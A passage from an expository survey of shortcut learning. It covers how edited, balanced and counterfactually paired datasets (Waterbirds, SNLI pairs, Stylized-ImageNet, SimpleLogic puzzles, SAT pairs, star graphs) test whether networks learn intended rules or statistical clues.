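then early in training the expected loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is below $\log 2$ for every example where the shortcut agrees with the label, and above $\log 2$ for every other example. A fifty-fifty guess has a loss of exactly $\log 2$. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the photographs, the condition holds unless the bird is at least 90% as strong a feature as the background.

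Their remedy uses two networks. The first gives extra weight to examples that it already finds easy, which pushes it further towards the shortcut. The researchers then freeze it and add its log-probabilities to the second network's outputs during training. The second network gains little from examples that the first already gets right, so it has to learn something else. Each network gives every photograph a difficulty score, and the researchers use both scores to choose which photographs to keep. A standard network trained on a chosen 10% of Waterbirds improved by 11.33% on its worst combination of bird and background. The method assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended rule. If the intended rule were easier, the first network would learn that instead, and each score would measure what the other was meant to measure.

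### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of an existing example and a slightly edited copy with a different label. Making these pairs adds new examples to a dataset, which filtering cannot do. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example whose premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis that the two children are eating something follows from the premise, but changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis makes it a contradiction. All the other words now occur once with each label in the pair, so they no longer help to predict the label.

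The same mechanism can also hide useful features. Joshi and He show this in a simple model where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the average value of feature $j$ is $y\mu_j$. An annotator flips the label to $-y$ and changes some features to match, but leaves feature $j$ alone. In the original example, the product of label and feature averages $y \cdot y\mu_j = \mu_j$. In the edited copy it averages $-y \cdot y\mu_j = -\mu_j$. Over the pair,

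$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_j + \tfrac{1}{2}(-\mu_j) = 0.$$

A linear model trained on many such pairs gives feature $j$ no weight. That is desirable if $j$ is a shortcut, but the model also gives no weight to any part of the intended rule that the annotators didn't edit. If they always change the verb, nothing in the pairs trains the model to respond when "two children" becomes "three children". Joshi and He prove that when the edited features carry too little of the signal, training on the pairs produces a worse model than training without them.

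They then tested this on pairs that crowdworkers had written for SNLI. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edits of one type. As a control, they trained it on the same number of ordinary examples.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |

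Training on insertions helped with insertions and deletions but hurt on the other four types of edit. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, however, training on pairs with replaced words also improved accuracy on several other types of edit. In line with the theory, including more types of edit while keeping the total number of examples fixed improved accuracy on MultiNLI, a dataset with text from many genres.

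But even the full variety of edits did not help RoBERTa, a strong model, which scored 70.0% on MultiNLI after training on the pairs and 73.8% after training on ordinary examples. BERT, an older model with less pretraining, did about equally well with both. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had already reported that pairs were no better than a similar amount of ordinary data, and sometimes made models less robust to challenge examples.

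The edits also strengthened an existing clue, since hypotheses with a negation word were even more likely to be contradictions in the crowdworkers' pairs than in the original data. This is presumably because adding "not" is a quick way to create a contradiction. Joshi and He tested models on MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary examples and 55.7% after training on the crowdworkers' pairs.

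Larger edits may avoid some of this narrowness. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes machine-written counterfactual film reviews that change more than the minimum number of words. Models trained with them did better on most out-of-distribution tests than models trained with crowdsourced pairs. Models trained with the crowdsourced pairs still did better on tests that people had written in the same way as those pairs.

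By 2025 a language model could write and check such pairs cheaply. Román Jaimes had GPT-5 mini rewrite the premise while keeping the hypothesis the same, and kept a pair only if two AI judges both accepted it. Each hypothesis therefore appears with two different labels. "Nobody is" had always appeared with the contradiction label, but in the resulting test set it did so only half the time. A model that ignores the premise cannot get both halves of a pair right. The model trained on ordinary SNLI got both right in 63.5% of cases, and further training on the pairs raised this to 81.0%. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 84.1%, but it fell only to 88.4% when the training mixed in an equal number of ordinary examples, redrawn for each pass through the data.

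This is a large improvement, but the same procedure produced both the training and test pairs, and it introduced a new clue. It turns entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral examples into one or the other, so it never produces a neutral example. A model that detects GPT-5 mini's style in a premise can therefore rule out "neutral" without using the hypothesis. Nobody has shown that ELECTRA-Small does this, but a test on human-written pairs would be more convincing.

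### Datasets with only robust or only fragile features

Researchers can edit every pixel of an image, which allows more drastic experiments. An adversarial example is an input with a tiny change, usually invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these errors occur because networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Another explanation is that the errors are flukes, caused by the huge number of possible images or by accidents in the training sample.

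They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a number to each image. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Useful features that fail the second condition are non-robust, or fragile. Ears and tails are probably robust features of cats, while a faint pattern across the pixels might predict "cat" equally well but be fragile.

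The hypothesis leads to two predictions. If fragile features cause the vulnerability, then removing them from the data should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. If the features are also useful, a network that learns only from them should still recognise normal photographs.

To test the first prediction, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They started with a network made robust by adversarial training, which is training on images with the worst permitted changes. For each photograph, they took a second one at random and gradually adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer gave nearly the same output for both. They gave the adjusted image the first photograph's label. The features the robust network uses now matched the label, while everything else came from a random photograph and didn't help predict the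 label. As a control, they built another dataset in the same way using an ordinary network.

They then trained new networks and tested them on the original test photographs, with and without an attack:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.4% | 21.9% |
| Control dataset, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.0% |
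| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 70.9% |

Changing only the images made the network more robust, and the control rules out the editing procedure as the cause. However, the network was still far less robust than the one that had supplied the features.

For the second prediction, they took each photograph, say of a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat". They changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classified the image as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". To a person, the dataset looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. In one version they chose the new class at random, so visible features were almost useless for predicting the label. In the other they used a fixed rule that replaced each class with the next one. Visible features predicted these training labels well, but a network that relied on them would be wrong on normal photographs.

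New networks trained on these datasets scored 63.3% and 43.7% on the unmodified test photographs, where chance is 10%. On nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%. The fixed-rule version is more convincing because visible features could only have lowered the score. The networks must have learned something from the tiny changes that also holds for normal photographs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all adversarial examples are flukes. The results also suggest that the ordinary network relied on such features, since the new networks learned from the same changes that had altered its answers.

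In reply, Gabriel Goh found that a little information from robust features leaks into the random version, enough to account for a small part of its accuracy, but this doesn't explain the result for the fixed-rule version. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and claim only that fragile features are one cause of the vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular network's weights. The current position is that some adversarial examples are features and others are bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the word "features" by comparing how useful the fragile patterns are under different training methods. On that view, a pattern that helps only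 a network trained on labels is closer to a shortcut than to a real property of the images.

### Removing texture from ImageNet

Some of the researchers behind the stars and moons example had earlier used an edited dataset to study a shortcut that people can see. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) examined whether convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects by shape or mostly by surface texture.

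They first created images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They counted only answers that matched one or the other. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

This could have been a limitation of the architecture, so they retrained the network on new data. They made Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The overall shape mostly survived, but the texture now came from the painting and no longer helped to predict the object. To check this, they used networks that can only use small patches of an image. The most restricted one, limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10.0% of stylized images when trained on those.

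A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet chose the shape in 81% of the conflict images. It also scored 82.6%, again counting the top five guesses, on ordinary photographs, which it had never seen in training. A network trained on ordinary photographs scored only 16.4% on stylized ones. The researchers made the conflict images with a different technique from the training images, so the network had not just learned to ignore the effects of one technique. This supports the claim that the same architecture can learn to rely on shape if texture no longer predicts the label in the training data.

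Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the attribution claim about ordinary networks. They point out that the "texture" in the conflict images also contained colours and pieces of outline, and that it took up more space than the shape because it covered the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues object to the forced choice too, because a network may prefer the more noticeable cue in a conflict without depending on it in normal photographs.

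They instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape.

| Share of accuracy kept | Texture weakened | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
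| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on local shape. But the treatments differed in strength. By their own measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling on the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, as they acknowledge. The gap between 80% and 28% therefore does not fairly measure how much more the network depends on local shape than on texture.

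The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues counted many bottles side by side as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape, and some of what they called texture is local shape in the newer terminology. In both sets of experiments, the ordinary ResNet-50 performed well without an object's overall outline. The newer results cast doubt on the claim that it mainly uses surface patterns, but not on the retraining result. The difference between basic and modern training is further evidence that reliance on a cue can change without a change of architecture.

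The cues a network relies on also depend on the data. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images, removing colour did the most harm to performance on most of the medical datasets, and the network depended on texture most strongly for satellite images. In those fields, colour or texture may be part of the intended rule, in which case removing it would make the task harder without removing a shortcut.

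### Clues that nobody can see

Medical images can also contain clues that are invisible to people. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) uses breast scans from more than 900 patients at one hospital, along with over 100 recorded facts about the patients and the scanners. The task was to distinguish image slices with a tumour from slices without one. The researchers selected the training data so that every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. The validation data, used to choose the best model, had the same pattern, but the test patients were a random sample.

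ResNet-50 reached 99% accuracy in validation and 52% on the test. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results. With randomly chosen patients and fewer training images, the same kind of network scored 77% on the test, so it could learn something about tumours when field strength didn't predict the answer. Won and colleagues say the two kinds of scan look the same to the eye.

An equally perfect correlation with ethnicity lowered test accuracy much less, to 72%, and part of that drop may be due to the smaller training set. A fact in the patient's records can predict the label perfectly and still be hard to read from the image, so auditing the records alone would not show which correlations a network will use.

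Won and colleagues describe their randomly sampled data as free of spurious correlations, but that claim is too strong. Like any held-out test, theirs cannot reveal a spurious correlation that holds across all of the hospital's scans. Every collection in this section has the same problem, because editing removes only the spurious correlations that the designers, or the model they used as a filter, found.

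Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several methods for correcting image networks when data are scarce and the shortcut is very strong. The most consistent method, which Bender helped to develop, adds generated counterfactual images to the training data. This result is more encouraging than most of those for text. Most of the other methods require someone to label which images contain the shortcut. People often cannot do this, and an automatic tool performed poorly when exceptions to the shortcut were rare. Rare exceptions also make it hard to choose between models, because models that use the shortcut score well on a validation set that also contains it. In the scanner experiment, Won and colleagues kept the model with the highest validation accuracy, and that model had learned to recognise the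 scanner.

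## Logic puzzles with statistical clues removed

Unlike real collections, computer-generated puzzles have no wrong labels, because a program works out every answer, and no annotators whose habits could give the answers away. They can still contain statistical clues, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Their puzzles followed a rule that they proved the language model BERT can represent.

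### Puzzles that BERT can solve in principle

The puzzles, called SimpleLogic, are about someone named Alice. Each one lists facts ("Alice is lonely") and rules ("If lonely, then tame"), and the task is to decide whether another statement about Alice follows. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't matter. There are up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion.

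In one SimpleLogic puzzle with more than 60 rules, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the question is whether she is dull. Lonely implies tame, tame implies friendly, and friendly implies dull, so the answer is True. The shortest proof takes three steps, so the puzzle has a depth of 3. Depths in SimpleLogic range from 0 to 6.

The intended procedure is forward chaining. It starts with the facts and repeatedly adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions all hold, until nothing new appears. The answer is True if the statement in question is among the results.

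Zhang and colleagues chose weights by hand that make BERT solve these puzzles. The first layer turns each rule into three conditions and a conclusion, adding dummy conditions that are always true where needed. In each later layer, a condition gets a value of at least 0.8 if the model has already proved it, and at most 0.2 otherwise. The layer marks the conclusion as proved only if the three values add up to at least 2.4. They always do when all three conditions are proved, but if any condition is unproved, the sum is at most 2.2. Each of these layers performs one round of forward chaining, and a BERT with $n$ layers can solve any puzzle that needs up to $n-2$ steps. With these weights, the standard 12-layer version solved every puzzle up to depth 10.

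BERT has been proven able to represent the rule that solves SimpleLogic, so if a trained BERT fails on SimpleLogic, the architecture is not too limited to represent the rule. The proof doesn't show that training will find weights that implement it.

### Accuracy collapses with a different generator

Drawing puzzles uniformly from all possible ones would give a very monotonous dataset, because over 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods:

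- Rule-Priority first picks the number of adjectives, facts and rules, then fills in the facts and rules at random, and finally computes the answer.
- Label-Priority first decides which adjectives are true of Alice, and then adds random rules that are consistent with this.

They generated 560,000 puzzles with each method, with equal numbers at each depth, and trained a separate BERT on each set.

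| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 66.9% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

Forward chaining gives the right answer however the puzzles were generated, so a model that had learned it would do equally well in every row. Training on a mixture of both sets didn't solve the problem. That model scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new puzzles from the mixture, but 55.2% on a slightly modified version of Label-Priority that tends to allow more alternative proofs.

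Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. Their conclusion is convincing for the model trained on Label-Priority, which did badly on Rule-Priority puzzles that need only one step. The other model's accuracy fell more gradually, so it may have learned something close to the right procedure for short proofs and relied on statistical clues for longer ones.

Larger models do better. In *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025) trained language models on puzzles of at most three steps from a third generator, then tested them on simple Rule-Priority and Label-Priority puzzles. On the three-step Label-Priority puzzles, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 98.0% and a 3-billion-parameter one 68.8%. Some of the remaining errors occurred because Label-Priority puzzles sometimes state the same premise twice. Adding duplicates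 lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy even though they make no logical difference.

By late 2025, the strongest models could solve such puzzles without special training. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 100% on puzzles like these up to depth 11, even with random characters in place of the adjectives. But GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, and its training data are not public, so we can't infer from this result what a network learns from a particular set of puzzles.

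### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

The number of rules in a puzzle is a clue to its answer because adding a rule can make a statement provable but can never invalidate an existing proof. If the adjectives, facts and question stay the same and the rules are random, each extra rule can therefore only raise the probability that the answer is True. In the Rule-Priority puzzles, the answer is True for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

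Label-Priority chooses the answers first, so this argument doesn't directly apply to it, but Zhang and colleagues measured the same trend in its puzzles and in uniformly drawn ones. The strength of the trend differs between the methods, so a model that has learned how the rule count relates to the answer in one set will misjudge puzzles from another.

Other counts are clues for similar reasons. More facts make a proof more likely, and longer rules make one less likely because more conditions have to hold. Zhang and colleagues expect that there are countless such clues, including combinations too complicated for people to think of.

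### Removing one clue

The number of rules is a clue to the answer unless half of the puzzles with each number of rules have the answer True. Discarding surplus puzzles with the more common answer would achieve this balance, but it would also change how common each number of rules is. Of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, only about 170 have the answer False, so keeping equal numbers of True and False leaves 339. Almost all of the 6,860 puzzles with 38 rules would remain. There would then be 20 times as many puzzles with 38 rules as with 80, up from three times as many originally.

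Zhang and colleagues therefore added two requirements: the spread of rule counts and the size of the dataset must both stay the same. Otherwise, a shortage of large puzzles or of data in general could explain a change in the results. To meet all three requirements, they generated ten times as many puzzles as they needed and discarded most of them. They did this only for puzzles with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the dataset.

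At depth 6, the results were:

| Trained on | Rule-Priority test | Balanced test | Label-Priority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced Rule-Priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The first model's drop from 95.5% to 88.3% is evidence that it relied on the number of rules. Zhang and colleagues overstate this slightly when they say that nothing else can explain the drop. Balancing also changes any clue correlated with the rule count. It raises the share of large puzzles with the answer False too, and those puzzles might be harder for other reasons. But the second model scored 94.4% on the same test, so they can't be much harder to learn.

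The rise from 57.3% to 68.1% suggests that the clue had kept BERT from learning something more general. It doesn't show that the second model reasons correctly, since 68.1% is still closer to guessing than to its 97.0% on ordinary Rule-Priority puzzles. The model may have relied on other clues that remained in the data. Zhang and colleagues give only one score for each condition, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with different random seeds.

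### The cost of discarding puzzles

Suppose there are $N$ puzzles with a certain rule count, and a share $p$ of them have the more common answer. The other $(1-p)N$ have the rarer one. A balanced set can keep all of those and an equal number of the rest, which makes $2(1-p)N$ puzzles. To end up with $N$ puzzles, the designer has to start with more by a factor of

$$k = \frac{N}{2(1-p)N} = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

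For 80 rules, $p$ is 0.927 and $k$ is about 6.8. As $p$ approaches 1, $k$ grows without limit because exceptions become rarer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that balancing puzzles with up to 110 rules would take roughly 56 million puzzles, more than 100 times the original amount of data, and about 200 hours on a 40-core machine.

Clues in combination are more expensive still, because together they predict the answer better. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three:

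| What is known about the puzzle | Probability of True | Raw data needed |
|---|---|---|
| It has 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.5 times |
| Its facts and rules also contain 2.65 to 2.75 adjectives on average | 0.975 | 20.0 times |
| It also has 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 times |

(With the rounded probability, the formula gives 5.4 for the first row.) These figures are lower bounds, since other combinations of values may predict the answer better. Zhang and colleagues describe the growth as roughly exponential, though three numbers are weak evidence for that. They conclude that removing several clues together is computationally infeasible.

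Some of this extra generation is avoidable even if the designer does discard puzzles. Zhang and colleagues enlarged the whole dataset by the factor that the most lopsided rule counts required. But Rule-Priority sets the number of rules at the start, so a designer could generate about seven times as many puzzles with 80 rules and almost no extra ones with 38. The total number of puzzles generated would then depend on the average factor instead of the largest. This is harder for clues that the generator doesn't set directly, such as the average length of the facts and rules.

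### Building balanced pairs directly

A generator can also avoid most of the waste by constructing puzzles in pairs with opposite answers. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, had already done this for satisfiability problems. Such a problem is a list of clauses like "A or not B or C", and the question is whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Selsam and colleagues warned that crude statistics can give away the answers to randomly generated problems, and built their pairs as follows:

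1. Add random clauses one at a time until a conventional solver reports that the problem no longer has a solution.
2. Make a copy and reverse one item in the last clause, for example by changing "B" to "not B".

The copy always has a solution. Before the last clause was added, some choice of values satisfied all the others. That choice must make every item in the last clause false, because otherwise it would solve the original problem, which has no solution. Reversing one of those items makes it true, so the same choice satisfies every clause in the copy.

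The two problems have the same number of clauses, the same clause lengths and the same variables in the same places, so none of these features can predict the answer, even in combination. The designer didn't have to discard anything to achieve this, and the effort required no longer depends on how well the features predicted the answer in random problems.

Selsam and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network for sequences, on these pairs, but its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even on its training examples. NeuroSAT, a network they designed to pass information back and forth between clauses and variables, reached 85% on new problems. For 70% of the solvable problems, they could read a correct solution from its internal activity, although the training labels only indicated whether a solution existed. This is good evidence that it searches for solutions. When they trained the same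 architecture on data where every unsolvable problem contained a small contradiction, it learned to detect the contradictions instead.

Zhang and colleagues' claim of infeasibility therefore holds for one particular method, generating puzzles at random and discarding most of them. They are right that nobody can list every clue, but a designer can balance many clues at once without discarding most of the puzzles. The disadvantage of pairs is that they change which puzzles the network sees. Every problem in Selsam and colleagues' dataset is one small edit away from having the opposite answer, so the dataset lacks clear-cut cases.

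### Near-identical puzzles with opposite answers

Vompa and Tammet (2026) applied pairing to SimpleLogic in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. They studied implicit deduction, in which a network answers without first writing out the steps.

Vompa and Tammet began by balancing the puzzles by the number of rounds of forward chaining, which removed a clue that the earlier balancing by depth had left in place. When a statement can't be proved, the depth of the puzzle depends on how one searches, and Zhang and colleagues had measured it by working backwards from the statement. In most puzzles with unprovable statements, forward chaining runs out of new conclusions after only a few rounds, so the number of rounds helped to predict the answer.

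They then gave each puzzle a partner with the opposite answer. To make an unprovable statement provable, their program adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion. Making a provable statement unprovable is harder in Rule-Priority puzzles, which often contain several proofs. The program removes rules or facts one at a time until no proof is left, and usually adds a harmless replacement after each removal. For instance, it might replace "If calm, then proud" with "If rude, then proud" in a puzzle where nothing implies that Alice is rude. This keeps the total number of rules and the number that conclude "proud" the same.

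The table shows how strongly some features correlate with the answer in the Rule-Priority data. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Feature | Original puzzles | Partners | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Number of rules that conclude the statement in question | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 |

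The number of rules barely helps predict whether a puzzle is provable in the combined data, but the other two features are still somewhat informative. Vompa and Tammet also point out a weakness in the partners. A provable puzzle with many rules gets an unprovable partner with many rules, so the correlation between the number of rules and provability is reversed among the partners. A network that could tell originals from partners could therefore use the number of rules to predict provability in both groups.

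Creating new partners for all 15 passes through the training data took about 12 hours on 20 processor cores, or 240 core-hours for roughly 10 million partners. Zhang and colleagues needed 800 core-hours to balance one clue in 560,000 puzzles. The hardware and programs differed, and the 12 hours don't include generating the original puzzles, but discarding puzzles clearly took more computing time.

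### What the pairs did for learning

Vompa and Tammet trained small eight-layer transformers on Rule-Priority puzzles up to depth 6. In some versions, the network also learned to write proofs. It still gave its immediate answer without seeing the written steps, so learning to write proofs could help only by changing the weights that both tasks share. The table gives the accuracy of the immediate answers on puzzles up to depth 6.

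| Training | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 87.9% | 56.8% |
| Answers only, with partners | 55.7% | 58.2% |
| Answers and proofs | 92.6% | 66.3% |
| Answers and proofs, with partners | 93.0% | 77.7% |
| Answers and proofs, whole puzzle visible | 98.4% | 81.0% |
| Answers and proofs, whole puzzle visible, with partners | 98.4% | 85.7% |

("Whole puzzle visible" means that the network can use later parts of the puzzle when it processes earlier ones. Language models normally can't do this.)

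When the network learned from answers alone, adding the partners reduced it nearly to guessing, even on the kind of puzzle it had trained on. Vompa and Tammet suggest that without the clues it had no useful signal to learn from. Balancing can make a rule much harder to find, a risk that Gollakota and colleagues' theorem raised for a different kind of learner. The same architecture did much better once it also learned to write proofs, so the failure came from the training.

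The partners improved transfer to Label-Priority in versions that also learned to write proofs. Adding the partners doubled the amount of data, but that doesn't fully explain the improvement. With equally large datasets and three seeds, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 85.1% when half of the puzzles were partners. The gain varied considerably between seeds, so its exact size is uncertain. Removing clues helped less than learning to write proofs did. Averaged over all the trained versions, learning proofs added 18.9 points on Label-Priority, while the partners added 7.1 points to versions that also learned proofs.

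Adding layers closed most of the remaining gap:

| Layers | Label-Priority, depth 0–6 | Label-Priority, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 62.7% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 60.3% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 72.0% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 93.2% |

Although these networks had trained only on Rule-Priority puzzles, the 128-layer network also scored 100.0% on the modified version of Label-Priority, on which Zhang and colleagues' model had fallen to 55.2% at depth 6. This strongly supports the claim that a transformer has the capacity to learn deduction from one generator's puzzles and apply it to another's. But the network needed a lot of help. Besides the partners and the proofs, it received labels marking each word as part of a fact, a condition or a conclusion. Without the training on proofs, networks with 16 and 32 layers did worse than one with eight.

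The transfer was also weaker for proofs longer than those in training. At depths 7 to 12, the 128-layer network scored 98.3% when it wrote out its steps and 93.2% when it answered immediately. With up to 60 adjectives instead of 30, these scores fell to 83.0% and 78.0%.

To find out which procedure their networks had learned, Vompa and Tammet used probes to identify the layer at which the correct answer emerged in an eight-layer network. When each rule had three conditions, the answer took about as many layers as the proof had steps, as one would expect from forward chaining. With one condition per rule, a six-step proof needed only about three layers. This suggests that the network was merging rules, for example by combining "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" into "if A, then C". It may therefore have learned more than one correct procedure from the same puzzles.

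## Graph problems that separate search from guesswork

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between them, called edges. In a directed graph, edges run one way, and a path is a series of edges that leads from one vertex to another. A rule with a single condition, such as "if lonely, then tame", is an edge from one adjective to another, and a proof is a path along such edges.

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, give a small example with five edges: 8→3, 3→6, 8→4, 4→1 and 2→3. The start is 8, the goal is 6, and the network has to name the next vertex on the path. The candidates are 3 and 4. Looking one step ahead doesn't settle the choice, because neither is the goal. Looking two steps ahead does, because 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads only to 1. This problem therefore has a lookahead of 2. In general, the lookahead is

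$$L = \min\big(\text{length of the path to the goal},\ \text{length of the longest wrong branch}\big),$$

since someone who has followed every wrong branch to its end also has the answer.

In an undirected graph, edges can be followed in either direction. The distance between two vertices is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, and the diameter is the greatest distance between any two vertices that have a path between them. If the five edges in the example were undirected, the diameter would be 4, the distance from vertex 1 to vertex 6.

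Small transformers often fail at graph search problems. They may be unable to learn to search, or they may be able to learn but resort to guessing because ordinary training data reward it. If the second explanation is right, the same kind of network should learn to search when trained on data that don't reward guessing.

### A training format that supplies its own shortcut

The best-known failure comes from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). In its star graphs, several arms of equal length lead away from the start, and the goal is at the end of one arm. The network receives the start, the goal, and a randomly ordered list of all the edges, and must write out the whole path. The path is easy to find by tracing the edges back from the goal, because only one edge leads into each vertex along an arm.

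Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, in which the network receives the correct answer up to each position and predicts what comes next. If the path is 8, 3, 6, 5, the network already has the 3 in its input when it must predict 6, so it only needs to find the edge that begins at 3. This shortcut works for every vertex except the first one after the start, where each arm begins with a different edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

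Once the network has learned the cheat, it can learn to search only from the first step. That step is hard to learn on its own because a partly correct solution does no better than guessing. If the network has to combine $l$ operations and there are $c$ candidates for each, only one of the $c^l$ combinations gives the right answer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba networks, which have a different architecture, on 200,000 star graphs until the networks fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same size and shape, accuracy was about $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of arms. To check the explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained networks a randomly chosen first step. The networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

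They then changed the training format in two ways. In one version, they replaced the revealed part of the answer with dummy symbols. Most networks then failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, networks learned the whole task, including the first step. In the other, the network had to write the path backwards from the goal, and even small networks without pretraining learned to do so.

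The graphs came from the same generator each time, so the shortcut came from the way the training presented the answers, and more graphs would not have removed it. Unusually for a shortcut, it fails even on graphs just like those in training once the model is no longer given the previous vertex.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows that small changes in training can avoid the failure, which Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected was a general problem with planning in next-token prediction. Hiding or replacing some of the revealed vertices was enough for ordinary networks to learn small star graphs. They also learned some when each arm's edges appeared in order, mixed with the edges of other arms, although the cheat still worked in that format. Frydenlund proposes that the network needs easier subproblems to build on, such as reconstructing only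 the last part of an arm. These remedies worked less well as the arms became longer or more numerous.

### Three ways to generate graphs

Saparov and colleagues avoided the Clever Hans cheat by asking the model only for the next vertex, so training never revealed part of the path. They compared three distributions of graphs.

For the naive distribution, the generator puts the vertices in order and gives each one between one and four incoming edges from earlier vertices. It then shuffles the vertices' names and picks a start and a goal with a path between them. This can produce any graph with no cycles and at most four edges into each vertex, but the lookahead is usually 1 or 2 and almost never exceeds 6.

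The star distribution consists of star graphs whose arms vary in number and length. Many of these graphs require long searches, but they all have the same simple structure.

The balanced distribution has equal numbers of problems at each lookahead. To make one with lookahead $L$, the generator described by Saparov and colleagues does the following:

1. It builds a chain of $L$ edges from the start to the goal.
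2. It adds one or more wrong branches to the start, each with $L$ or $L+1$ edges. Neither the goal nor the end of a wrong branch is then fewer than $L$ steps away.
3. It adds a chain that leads into the start. Otherwise the start would be the only vertex with no incoming edge, which would give it away.
4. It adds more vertices with random connections, favouring vertices that already have many. Otherwise every other vertex would have exactly one incoming edge, and tracing back from the goal would never involve a choice.
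5. It shuffles the names of the vertices.

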